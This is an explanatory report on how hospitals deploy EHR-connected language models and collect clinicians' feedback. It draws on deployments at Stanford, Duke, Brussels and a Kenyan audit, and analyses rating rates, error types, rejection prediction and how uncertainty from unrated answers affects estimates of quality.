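# Medical language models in hospitals: how clinicians' feedback is collected, used and acted on

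## How a hospital language model works and what a feedback loop is

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that produces text in reply to questions or instructions, using patterns from the very large body of text it was trained on. In 2025 several university hospitals began to connect such models to the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, test results, orders and letters, so that doctors and nurses could question a record in ordinary language. At Stanford, more than 3,400 people were using one such tool, ChatEHR, by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page by one of the groups behind it. A "clinical language model" is any large language model that clinicians use for patient care, whether it was trained for medicine or for general use.

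Some of the answers are wrong or useless. Hospitals therefore use a feedback loop, in which they ask clinicians to report these answers, and staff review the reports, change the system and test the change.

Clinicians use the tools mostly to get through long records. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, classified 80,465 requests to Scout, the tool at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. About 40% were for a summary. Looking up a fact, drafting a note or letter, and making an assessment, such as calculating a risk score or checking whether a patient qualifies for a treatment, each made up roughly 15%. Most of the rest were for a completed form or table. Help with diagnosis and treatment is a smaller part of the work. It accounted for 11% of conversations with the assistant at the Saint-Luc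 university hospital in Brussels, described by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*.

That smaller part is also the one that worries staff. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group of 30 people at Lausanne University Hospital, most of them staff, ranked seven possible uses. The group ranked a chatbot for clinical decisions first for its effect on quality of care and last for safety.

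### From question to answer

An invented case shows the parts of such a system. A confused 78-year-old woman arrives at night with a broken hip. The anaesthetist wants to numb her legs with an injection into the lower spine. If her blood clots poorly, the needle can cause a bleed that presses on the nerves and paralyses her legs, so he needs to know about any drug that impairs clotting. Her family doctor stopped one such drug, apixaban, four days ago, but she still takes another, clopidogrel, which a cardiologist at another hospital prescribed two months ago after placing a stent in a heart artery. The anaesthetist knows none of this. He opens the tool inside her chart and types, "Is she on blood thinners?"

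Because the clinician opens the tool from the patient's chart, the EHR can send it the identities of both the clinician and the patient. In Brussels, the EHR also issues a digital pass that limits the tool to data the clinician is already allowed to see.

Next the software fetches parts of the record, a step called retrieval. The model's training contained nothing about this patient, so any information it uses about them must be sent with the question. The whole record is often too long for the model to take in at once, and sending it is expensive even when it fits. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, sampled 68 Stanford patients and found that they had a median of 400 notes each and that one had 9,319.

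Hospitals choose what to send the model in different ways. The Brussels software always includes allergies, chronic conditions and current medicines. It then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and the ten most recent letters and reports from other care providers. In ChatEHR, the clinician picks the types of data and the time range. Other systems search the notes for words in the question or for passages close to it in meaning. Cahoon and colleagues found that searching by meaning brought up at least as many relevant facts as sending the newest notes, with 69% less text.

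The software then adds the system prompt, a set of instructions that the hospital's developers write once and that accompanies every question. Stanford's prompt, printed in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), instructs the model to answer only from the patient's notes, to avoid filling gaps with assumptions or general medical knowledge, and to explain when information is missing. The Stanford team tested three drafts on 50 patient-question pairs and kept the one whose answers a physician scored highest.

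The model's answer depends on all this text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training and that stay the same from one question to the next. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) compares retraining a model to enlarging a writer's memory, and retrieval to giving the writer a library. It cites a test on cancer treatment in which giving a model access to international guidelines raised its share of correct answers from 57% to 84%.

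The anaesthetist reads the model's answer: "She took apixaban for atrial fibrillation until her family doctor stopped it four days ago." Links to the source documents appear below it. He can check the documents, act on the answer or reject it. The software logs the exchange. A Stanford log entry contains the question, the data sources and time range, the answer and any rating, so staff can later reconstruct what happened.

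### Accuracy, relevance and harm

An answer is accurate if it agrees with the patient's record and with medical knowledge. An unsupported claim is a statement that the record contradicts or does not contain. An answer is relevant if it addresses what the clinician asked and needs to know for this patient. If the model had told the anaesthetist that the woman has had high blood pressure since 2009 and takes amlodipine for it, the answer could have been completely accurate but of no use.

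The answer he got is accurate and relevant, but it is dangerous because it leaves out the clopidogrel. Four days is normally long enough for apixaban to clear, so an anaesthetist who trusts the answer may well go ahead with the injection. An omission is clinically important information that an answer leaves out. Workum and colleagues reasonably treat completeness as part of accuracy, but there is a practical case for separating them, because a reviewer who checks this answer sentence by sentence against the record will find nothing wrong with it.

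Models also seem to omit facts more often than they invent them. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models on 508 questions about real records, with answers that physicians had checked. The best combination of model and retrieval method included 78% of the facts in the checked answers. In a sample of the models' answers, 99.2% of the facts agreed with the record. The 78% probably understates performance a little, because clinicians differ over which facts belong in a good answer, and Cahoon and colleagues report that scoring against a single reference answer makes models look worse than they are.

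Harm means injury to a patient, and potential harm means a reviewer's judgement that acting on an answer could injure one. In Stanford's checks of summaries, the reviewer is a language model, which rates the worst harm that each unedited summary could cause on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (death). If a nurse finds a box of clopidogrel in the woman's handbag and the anaesthetist changes his plan, the answer's potential harm was severe even though no injury occurred.

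Counting injuries requires following the patients. Griot and colleagues collected no patient outcomes, and Yeh and colleagues write that they did not establish the tool's effects on safety. Figures on harm from hospital systems therefore usually describe potential harm.

### Round the loop

The anaesthetist goes back to the tool, clicks the thumbs-down icon, picks "omission" from a list of reasons and types a comment about the missing clopidogrel. This is explicit feedback, meaning a rating, reason or comment that a clinician deliberately submits. The forms differ between hospitals. ChatEHR offers thumbs up and down with a comment box, while the Brussels form also lists reasons such as hallucination (invented content), irrelevance and omission.

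Much of the information in a clinician's feedback is in the reason and comment that accompany the rating. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* that a clinician may reject a correct answer because its style or content does not suit the task. If the clinician gives only a thumbs-down, staff have to guess why.

Implicit feedback is behaviour that staff read as a sign of an answer's quality, such as a clinician copying the answer, editing it, or ignoring it and searching the chart by hand. It takes the clinician no time, so Griot and colleagues suggest recording signals like the time until the next question. But it is ambiguous, because a doctor who pastes an answer straight into a note may have found it excellent or may have been too busy to check it.

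Someone then has to read the report. In Brussels, the project team sorts reports as they come in, gives priority to failures of clinical reasoning or retrieval, and meets monthly to go through the reports. A reviewer compares the logged answer with the record and decides whether the complaint is correct. If it is, the team looks for the cause and makes a change.

Before release, the team has to test the change on the question that failed and on others that used to work, since one repair can cause another fault. The Brussels hospital runs each new model through a medical examination test and its own standard tasks. A group of physicians then tries changes and new models in their own clinical work for a fixed period and decides whether everyone else gets the new version.

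### One omission, five possible causes

Finding the cause is the hardest of these steps, because quite different faults can produce the same sentence on the screen. The anaesthetist's answer could have lost the clopidogrel in any of these ways:

| Where the fault lies | What went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The cardiologist's letter never reached the EHR, or arrived as a scan that the software cannot read | Connect the source, or convert scans to text |
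| Retrieval | The letter is in the EHR, but the software fetched only the last 30 days | Change the search or the time range |
| Instructions | The model received the letter, but the system prompt restricts answers about drugs to the hospital's own medication list | Rewrite the prompt |
| Model | The model received the letter and sound instructions, and its answer still left the drug out | Tighten the instructions, change models or fine-tune |
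| Question | "Blood thinners" is a loose term, and the model took it in the narrow sense of anticoagulants, a class that includes apixaban but not clopidogrel | Train users, or have the tool state how it interpreted the question |

To tell these apart, a reviewer can first check whether the letter is in the EHR and, if so, whether the software included it in the text it sent to the model. If it did, the reviewer can run the question again with a different prompt, wording or model and see when the drug appears.

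Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, appears in only one row of the table, as one of several options. It cannot supply the contents of a letter that the hospital never received.

Real complaints are spread in much the same way. One Brussels physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports, because the hospital's data interface had not indexed the pathology reports properly. Another complaint concerned the phrase "the treating ophthalmologist", which the user had meant to refer to the outside eye doctor who referred the patient. Clearer wording would have resolved the confusion. A third complaint fits the model row better, because the assistant found the right data for a bleeding-risk score but misinterpreted one item, which counts only active bleeding.

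Yeh and colleagues followed two defects at Duke until they were repaired. The team found the first during testing in May 2026. A part of the software that gathers evidence could fail midway, leaving the model to write an answer without evidence. The software checked for evidence too early to catch this failure. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before every release.

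The second defect was found in April 2026, while clinicians were evaluating a task that drafts hospital discharge summaries. The model occasionally misread doses that doctors had described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Although the problem was in how the model read the text, the team fixed it by changing the instructions, telling the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. They added the rule first to that task and eventually to the system prompt for all users. No faulty summary had reached a patient's chart.

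Neither repair changed the model's weights. Two defects are too few to show how often each cause occurs, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete series of incidents. Deliberate testing found both defects before any clinician had complained from the ward. The first defect led Duke to build a reporting form into the tool, because informal messages were too slow for the growing number of users.

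### Why examination results are not enough

Hospitals need reports from the wards even though language models do very well on medical examinations, partly because researchers chose those examinations for convenience. The researcher Deborah Raji says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that they are simply the most available medical tests. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, nearly half of which used examination-style questions and only 5% of which used real patient data. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, likens testing models with examination questions to judging a driver by the written test.

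Handler also describes an experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the correct option became "none of the other answers". The accuracy of some models fell by more than a third. This evidence is limited because newer models, which may perform better, have replaced many of those in the studies she covers.

A better reason holds however capable the model is. An examination question supplies the facts that the candidate needs, but in the anaesthetist's case the difficulty was getting a two-month-old letter from another hospital to the model, which examination scores don't measure. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes another problem with supplying data. Stanford's engineers first used a database that updated only once a night, and had to replace it because clinicians need current data.

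A hospital also cannot foresee everything that clinicians will ask. Shah and colleagues sorted the requests that ChatEHR received after its launch into 849 kinds of task. Only ten of the twenty most common kinds matched an entry in an existing catalogue of 121 medical tasks that clinicians had helped to compile. Shah and colleagues could identify the other ten only because the hospital had kept logs of what its staff typed.

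## Ratings and usage records from hospitals where the model is in daily use

A log like Stanford's holds every question and answer, but it holds the clinician's opinion of an answer only if the clinician clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. At Stanford and at Saint-Luc in Brussels, clinicians rated between about 1% and 6% of answers. Those few ratings have helped staff find real faults, and one correct complaint about missing pathology reports is enough to start a repair. But the unrated answers matter a great deal when staff want to estimate how often a tool fails.

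### ChatEHR at Stanford

Stanford began testing ChatEHR's chat window in January 2025 with 15 users and had 150 by June. During those months the team gathered feedback mostly by asking clinicians for it. Shah and colleagues describe two surveys, 15 interviews, a demonstration for 40 nurses and a Microsoft Teams channel where users could post problems at any time. This feedback led to several features, including the choice of time range and the connection to records from other hospitals.

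On 9 September 2025 the hospital opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants). It asked them to watch a training video, which stressed that they must verify the tool's answers before using them in a decision. In the first three months 1,075 people completed the training and held some 23,000 sessions. On a typical day about 100 people used the tool and asked about three questions each.

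Roughly 5% of users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with or without a comment, and two-thirds of this feedback was positive. Taken literally, 5% of 1,075 users is about 54 people. This share of users is different from the feedback rate, which is the share of answers that receive a rating. Unell and colleagues, who analysed a longer stretch of Stanford's ratings, write that 1.6% of users gave feedback, but their figure comes from 1,196 ratings on 74,729 interactions, so it is the feedback rate.

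Among the five most common tasks, approval ranged from 72.6% for summarising a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying what was keeping a patient from being discharged. It was 74.2% for reviewing a cancer history, 80.0% for a heart history and 91.7% for writing notes for a multidisciplinary team meeting. All five figures are above the overall rate of two-thirds, so the rarer requests must have averaged less than that.

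These percentages are reported without counts, and the counts are probably small. Unell and colleagues had 445 usable ratings from about the first twelve weeks, and users had asked the tool for hundreds of different things. A rate of 91.7% could come from eleven thumbs-up out of twelve. Users approved of 67.3% of the answers when they asked for a patient's history with an instruction ("summarize") and 77.3% when they asked with a question. Those counts are also missing and probably small, so the difference may be chance, but people who phrase the request as a question may also want something shorter.

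Clinicians can also approve of a model that makes many errors. An automated check of 719 summaries from the same months found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary.

### The assistant at Saint-Luc

The Brussels pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen of them used the assistant daily, and five stopped after trying it. The assistant could read only the hospital's own documents until the team switched on the full system in the last week. In the first week, the launch icon was missing for some patients, and the software sometimes failed to fetch documents.

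Griot and colleagues write in their methods section that clinicians score each answer on the rating form from 1 to 10. But the complete export of the pilot's feedback in their results contains only thumbs up and thumbs down, so the physicians evidently rated answers that way.

They rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%, with 25 thumbs up and 22 down. Sixteen of the negative ratings came with a reason:

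| Reason for a thumbs-down | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Omission | 6 |
| Other | 4 |
| Misunderstanding | 3 |
| Factual error | 2 |
| Hallucination | 1 |

The single hallucination was a statement that the patient's doctors were considering palliative care. This was not in the notes, though the physician who reported it said it was true. Some of the other complaints were not about medicine. One answer was in Spanish, and another had not appeared after three minutes.

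Omissions top the list, which fits the evidence that models leave out more than they invent, although some may be due to the missing outside documents. A physician can report an omission only if they know what is missing. One comment, "XY is the family doctor", could only have come from somebody who already knew who the family doctor was. The anaesthetist with the broken-hip patient did not know about the clopidogrel until the nurse opened the handbag, and before then would have had no reason to click thumbs-down.

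A thumbs-up also does not mean that the physician found no fault. Five of the 25 positive ratings came with a comment, and only two of the comments were praise. One of these thanked the assistant for suggesting tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. Two other comments reported clinical mistakes in answers that a dashboard counting only thumbs would record as successes. In one, the assistant had advised precautions against osteoporosis because a woman was on hormone therapy for breast cancer, but her drug, tamoxifen, strengthens the bones. In the other, which the physician began with three exclamation marks, the assistant had misread a letter about eye surgery and placed both halves of an operation on the same muscle.

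After the pilot, the hospital opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages and left 190 ratings, 90 positive and 100 negative. The feedback rate fell from 5.8% to just under 1%. The share of negative ratings rose from 47% to 53%, but with so few ratings this difference could easily be due to chance.

Griot and colleagues attribute the fall to the pilot's volunteers, who were keener than the average user and knew they were being watched. They suggest that the rate is low in general because clinicians are busy, giving no feedback takes no effort, an answer that is merely good enough gives no reason to click, and each extra step in a form makes more people give up. These explanations are plausible, but none of them comes from asking the clinicians who gave no feedback.

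### Predicting which answers clinicians reject

Even sparse ratings may contain a pattern that a hospital can use. Unell and colleagues used them to try to predict which answers Stanford's clinicians would give a thumbs-down, before the language model had written those answers. If such predictions were accurate enough, the software could add a warning to a risky answer, run an extra check on it or decline to answer.

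The 1,196 ratings date from September 2025 to April 2026. Keeping only the first question of each conversation and removing incomplete records and 11 tests by staff left 878 rated answers, of which clinicians had rejected 33.3%.

For each question, the researchers knew the text, the user's role and department, which of two OpenAI models would answer, and the length of the patient's record. They turned the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

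The researchers trained a model on each of the 31 possible combinations of the five items, using the first eight weeks of ratings, and compared the results on the next four weeks. The best combination included everything except the length of the record. They kept that combination and went through the following 19 weeks in order. For each week, they predicted the ratings and compared the predictions with what clinicians had clicked. They added that week's ratings to the training data only after this comparison, then retrained the model from scratch.

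The predictions had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.719. This means the model would give a randomly chosen rejected answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. The figure is uncertain because there were so few ratings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.670 to 0.767.

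The text of the question helped surprisingly little in predicting whether a user would accept the answer. A model given only that text scored 0.618, while one given the user's role, the department and the language model, but not the question, scored 0.715. GPT-4.1, a general language model that the researchers asked to make the same prediction, did barely better than chance.

It seems, then, that the classifier learned mainly who gives thumbs-down. Rejection rates differed widely between groups:

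| Group | Ratings | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Patient flow coordinators | 48 | 69% |
| Case management department | 26 | 65% |
| A cancer clinic | 30 | 57% |
| Physicians | 346 | 33% |
| Registered nurses | 189 | 32% |
| Nurse practitioners | 142 | 17% |
| A neurology department | 20 | 5% |

In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information. Another asked for a one-line description of a patient and got one that left out his pacemaker, his earlier stents and the cardiogenic shock (a failure of the heart to pump enough blood) for which he was admitted. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more specific detail, and that a high-level summary may be enough for nurse practitioners' work. That may be right, but the two groups also asked different questions, and so few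 ratings can come from only a few people. The high rejection rates among coordinators and case managers are harder to explain, because much of their work is arranging discharges, and questions about barriers to discharge had the highest approval rate in the launch months.

The two language models also differed widely, with users rejecting 46.6% of the answers from GPT-4o mini and 25.5% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. This is a reason to look more closely at GPT-4o mini, the older model, but the questions were not assigned to the models at random. The software chooses a model partly by the amount of text, and the mix of users may have differed too.

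An AUROC of 0.719 is of limited help when the software has to act on single answers. Of the 427 rated answers from the 19 weeks of testing, clinicians rejected 168. At the strictest setting that Unell and colleagues report, the model flags 25 answers, 22 of them correctly. Withholding those answers would be reasonable, but the model misses the other 146 rejections. At the loosest setting, it catches 167 of the 168 rejections but flags 415 answers, or 97% of the total, which is too many for the warning to help a clinician. A setting in between catches 138 rejections, with 125 false alarms.

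In the same figures, ratings became less frequent and more negative over time. In the first twelve weeks, clinicians left about 37 usable ratings a week and rejected roughly 28% of the answers they rated. In the 19 weeks of testing, they left about 23 a week and rejected 39%. The ratings alone cannot show whether the answers got worse or different people were rating them. The second explanation is at least as likely, since the September launch was for physicians and advanced practice providers and the later data include many nurses and coordinators.

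### What the unrated answers could hide

Unell and colleagues compared the rated questions with the rest and found the two sets roughly alike, with some marked exceptions. Residents, the doctors still in specialist training, use ChatEHR a lot but seldom rate it, and supplied 21 of the 878 ratings. Registered nurses, primary care staff and inpatient ward staff rate it far more often. The researchers leave a careful analysis of this bias to future work, but we can use simple arithmetic to estimate how large it might be.

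If a third of the 1,196 ratings were negative, clinicians rejected about 399 answers. They left another 73,533 unrated. The true rejection rate across all 74,729 answers would then be 0.5% if they would have accepted every unrated answer, and 98.9% if they would have rejected every one. In general, with N answers, n ratings and d negative ratings, the true rate lies between d/N and (d + N − n)/N. The distance between these limits is the share of answers that nobody rated, so collecting ten times as many ratings would not narrow it if use of the tool also grew tenfold.

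The Brussels figures give limits that are just as wide, if each message counts as one answer:

| Deployment | Answers | Ratings | Negative | Lowest possible rejection rate | Highest possible rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc, pilot | 815 | 47 | 22 | 2.7% | 96.9% |
| Saint-Luc, hospital-wide | 20,225 | 190 | 100 | 0.5% | 99.6% |
| ChatEHR | 74,729 | 1,196 | about 399 | 0.5% | 98.9% |

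Clinicians keep using the tool, so it is very unlikely that they dislike 98.9% of its answers. But any narrower range for the share they dislike depends on an assumption about the people who did not click a rating, and anyone reporting such a range should state that assumption.

The usual assumption is that silent users feel the same as those who rate. Anyone who quotes "two-thirds positive" as the tool's approval rate is assuming this, and it implies a rejection rate of 33%. A weaker assumption is that silent users resemble raters in the same role, so that a silent resident resembles a resident who rates. An analyst can then give residents' ratings more weight to make up for how few there are. At Stanford this would change little. Residents rejected 38% of the answers they rated, and if they had asked a fifth of all the questions, the corrected overall rate would be about 34%. The correction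 deals with differences between roles, but the larger worry is that users within any role may be more or less likely to rate a bad answer than a decent one.

If users who leave no rating are no more dissatisfied than those who do, the true rate of dissatisfaction is between 0.5% and 33%. Griot and colleagues remark that a merely adequate answer gives users no reason to click, which lends some support to this assumption. But the assumption could be wrong, because very good answers also prompt clicks, and a disappointed clinician may close the window without rating the answer and search the chart by hand.

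A more flexible approach is to guess how much more likely a clinician is to rate an answer they dislike than one they like. If that ratio is k and a third of the ratings are negative, the true rejection rate is 1/(2k + 1). With k = 1 this gives 33% again. If disliked answers are twice as likely to be rated, the true rate is 20%, and if they are five times as likely, it is 9%. If they are only half as likely, because annoyed users leave without clicking, it is 50%. All these values of k seem possible, and the ratings don't show which is correct.

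*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of a summary tool in which physicians had to rate every summary. Before the tool's release, ten physicians at UC San Diego tried it on recent patient records and marked 75 of 208 summaries, or 36%, as negative. That is close to Stanford's third, but the similarity doesn't show that voluntary ratings are about right, because the tools differed. The San Diego tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), several thousand words at most, for the notes and the summary together. The physicians complained of this limit 27 times. A much weaker tool with complete ratings and a better one with sparse ratings could have similar percentages by coincidence.

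The test also confirms what the Brussels comments suggest, that a thumbs-up does not mean an answer was free of faults. Kahl and colleagues found criticisms in the free-text comments on some summaries that physicians had rated as positive. The rejection rate would therefore not measure the error rate even if every clinician rated every answer.

### Hearing from the clinicians who stay silent

Griot and colleagues recommend shortening the feedback form, but the two deployments suggest that this won't achieve much alone, because most clinicians never start a rating. Rating an interaction in ChatEHR already takes only one click, and users rated 1.6% of interactions. In Brussels, the reasons and comments were optional, and physicians skipped the list of reasons in 21 of their 47 ratings. A short form may still keep clinicians from giving up halfway.

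Griot and colleagues also propose prompting users for brief positive comments. This would produce more ratings and a higher average, because more satisfied users would respond, but it would not show how users who don't respond feel.

It would be better for the software to request ratings at random, on, say, one answer in 50, chosen before anyone knows whether the answer is good. At Stanford's average of about 2,400 interactions a week, that would mean 47 requests a week across the whole hospital, compared with the 38 ratings a week that users volunteered. After a month or so, the hospital would have requested ratings on about 200 answers. If every clinician replied and a third of the ratings were negative, the estimate would be 33%, give or take six or seven percentage points. If only 70% replied, with a third of those ratings negative, the figure for all 200 answers could be anywhere from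 23% to 53%, depending on what the missing ratings would have been and before allowing for chance. That range is still wide, but it is far narrower than 0.5% to 98.9%, and it requires fewer ratings than Stanford already has.

The hospital could also require a rating before the user can continue, as the San Diego test did. Ten physicians who had agreed to evaluate a tool will put up with this, but users on a busy ward may press the nearest button just to get past the screen. Those meaningless ratings would be harder to detect than missing ones.

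Small pilots that ask for an opinion on every answer get more feedback than routine use does, even when giving it is optional. In one pilot of an inpatient chart-summary tool in the summer of 2025, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries and rated 172 of them, or 22%. They called 107 of these helpful and free of errors. They also commented on 124 summaries, and the team used a language model, Gemma 3, to split the comments into 331 points and label each by subject and tone. Of the 26 points about the tool's summaries of laboratory results, 21 were negative, as were all six about dates and times. Seven of the 11 points about its links to sources were positive.

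Sorting by software makes it practical to read comments from thousands of users, but someone has to check the labels. When Shah and colleagues had software sort 100 of Stanford's requests by medical task, two clinicians agreed with its choice 73.5% of the time on average. Two physicians in San Diego who sorted the comments by hand also disagreed on some, with an agreement of 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sorted comments are most useful as a list of things to investigate, and they do not include the opinions of clinicians who wrote nothing.

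Surveys reach more users than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic in which hospital physicians and advanced practice providers used ChatGPT Enterprise without a full connection to the EHR. Twenty of 28 users (71%) answered a survey near the start, and 17 of 35 (49%) answered one at the end. Both response rates are many times higher than those for thumbs ratings.

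Respondents reported changes in use and concerns that ratings of individual model answers could not show. The share who said they used the tool for clinical reasoning fell from 55% at the start to 29% at the end, by which time documentation and summaries had become the most common use. Concern about privacy rose from 20% to 41%, although the hospital had told participants that the account met the legal standard for patient data. One respondent described having to "double and triple check the work".

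Even at these response rates, the missing answers matter. The survey asked users how likely they were to recommend the tool, from 0 to 10. The researchers then computed a net promoter score, which is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The score fell from +20 to +11.8. The second figure came from 17 respondents, so one person changing from a 6 to a 7 would have raised it to +17.6. If the 18 users who did not reply had all answered 9 or 10, it would have been +57, and if they had all answered 6 or less, it would have been −46. Souaid and colleagues kept the surveys anonymous, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind or whether different people had answered.

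Clinicians also rate the tool as a whole in surveys, and these ratings reflect their trust in it as well as the quality of its answers. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a report on a summary tool in outpatient clinics, 95% of the clinicians surveyed rated the tool safe and 86% rated it accurate. None of them had seen all its summaries, so they could easily all have missed a rare but dangerous omission. Over half said that the summaries saved time, but the average saving recorded in the logs was 18 seconds a visit, which was not statistically significant. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* gives a median saving of 1.1 minutes per result, but this is the saving clinicians perceived, and only 93 of the 244 who had used that tool replied.

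Usage records cover everyone who uses a tool, including those who never rate it, but they are ambiguous. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consist of a single question. Shah and colleagues infer that clinicians use the tool to look things up rather than to reason with it. This is a reasonable interpretation, but some of those users may have left because the answer was poor.

Usage records are easier to interpret when they show what the clinician did with the text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a trial period at a large academic hospital where 100 physicians could start each reply from a language model's draft or from a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but a large part of it survived into the sent message in only 43% of those cases, or about a quarter of all replies. As implicit feedback on the drafts, the rate of choosing them is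 therefore more than twice the rate of keeping much of their text. The surviving drafts did not save a significant amount of time, since physicians took 153 seconds with them and 157 with a blank page.

In Duke's usage records for Scout, Yeh and colleagues found that 60% of users were active again one month after the month in which they started, and 46% were active six months after. Continued use is decent evidence that a tool is worth using, and the records include people who would never rate an answer. It is weak evidence that the answers are right, because clinicians who don't notice omissions have no reason to stop using the tool. Usage records can also mislead when a few people account for most of the activity. The fifth of users who used Scout most heavily on their active days ran 59% of all tasks, so any measure averaged over tasks mostly reflects their use.

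Shah and colleagues suggest recording how often users open the source documents behind an answer, which would measure how often they check it. A fall over the months would be worth knowing about, though it could reflect either earned trust or carelessness. To find out which, a hospital would have to have someone who had read the patient's record judge the same answers, then compare those judgements with the clicks.

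For some tasks, a hospital can collect clinicians' judgements as part of their work, without having to ask for feedback separately or guess at it. Besides the chat window, Stanford runs what it calls automations, which apply fixed instructions to lists of patients. One looks for inpatients who might benefit from hospice care, and another for surgical patients who might need a hospital physician as well as a surgeon. Staff review the flagged patients and record whether they agree. They agreed in 81% of the hospice cases and 77.9% of the surgical ones.

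The target agreement rate is sometimes low. For an automation that looks for infected surgical wounds, the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of flagged patients, because the hospital would rather have them discard many false alarms than miss an infection. The agreement rate also doesn't count infections the software misses, because reviewers never receive those cases.

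## Expert checks of answers that nobody rated

To find errors such as a missed wound infection, a hospital has to show reviewers some cases that nobody flagged. With a chat tool, it can draw answers at random from the logs, rated or not, and have physicians or software compare each one with the patient's record. This can catch errors that busy users don't notice, and the share of faulty answers in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole log.

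The reviewer needs the record as it stood when the clinician asked the question, because a result that arrived the next day could make a complete answer look incomplete. The reviewer also needs the parts of the record that the software did not send to the model. Suppose the model in the broken-hip case received only the last 30 days of notes. A reviewer who read only those notes would find nothing about clopidogrel and would pass the answer.

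### A review of 1,469 consultations in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) audited a tool used in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi to comment on diagnosis and treatment, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Most of the clinics' staff are clinical officers, non-physicians licensed to diagnose and prescribe. An officer can press a button to send the visit notes to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and then decide whether to change anything. The reviewers could compare the officer's first notes, the model's advice and the final notes.

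Officers used the tool in 36,670 consultations, 47% of the total, between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,500 from those in which officers had asked for the most detailed kind of comment, keeping age groups in proportion. They set aside 30 to test the reviewers and dropped one routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469.

The reviewers were 30 Kenyan physicians, chosen from 162 applicants. After half a day's training, they scored the 30 test records, which four of the researchers had already scored. All passed, though the test was lenient because it allowed up to half of a reviewer's scores to be one step away from the agreed answer. Each record then went to one physician, and a random tenth also went to a second, who scored them without seeing the first one's scores.

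| Finding | Consultations | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the model's answer | 50 | 3.4% |
| Potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful recommendation carried wholly or partly into the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk to the patient in the officer's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Risk fully removed after the model's advice | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk partly removed after the model's advice | 51 | 3.5% |

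The abstract describes all 118 consultations in the last two rows as fully mitigated, but the detailed results give the split shown here. The number 67 appears twice by coincidence.

The most common identifiable kind of hallucination was a misread drug name or abbreviation. An officer had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model interpreted this as female genital circumcision. The model also labelled a blood oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although that level can be normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

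A reviewer who looked only for hallucinations would have missed at least 65 of the 115 harmful answers, because there were only 50 hallucinations in total. The most common faults in the harmful answers were an unsuitable drug (54 answers) and failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis (37).

The clinics' quality team reviewed the follow-up records and incident reports of the patients concerned and found no injuries. This is reassuring but limited, since a patient who got worse and went elsewhere for care might not appear in those records.

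Officers adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations at least partly, while the model's advice reduced only 22% of the risks in their first notes. Agweyu and colleagues infer that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When the team re-examined the 37 recommendations that reviewers had called major safety concerns, many were judgement calls, and one reviewer had contributed ten of them. In most of the 37, the model had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer who did nothing would therefore keep the harmful advice in the final notes, but would have to change the notes for good advice to count. It would take an experiment to tell whether officers were deferring to the model (automation bias) or simply leaving their notes as they were.

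### What carries over to hospitals

A hospital could copy this audit's design, which combined random sampling, trained reviewers from outside the team, a comparison of notes before and after the advice, and follow-up of each patient who was exposed to a harmful answer. The percentages would not carry over to hospitals, partly because only 14 of the 1,469 patients were 60 or older. The model also received only about 670 tokens per consultation, including instructions, so the audit did not test whether it would miss a letter in a long patient record. Clinical officers have less training than hospital physicians, so they may gain more from good advice and be slower to recognise bad advice.

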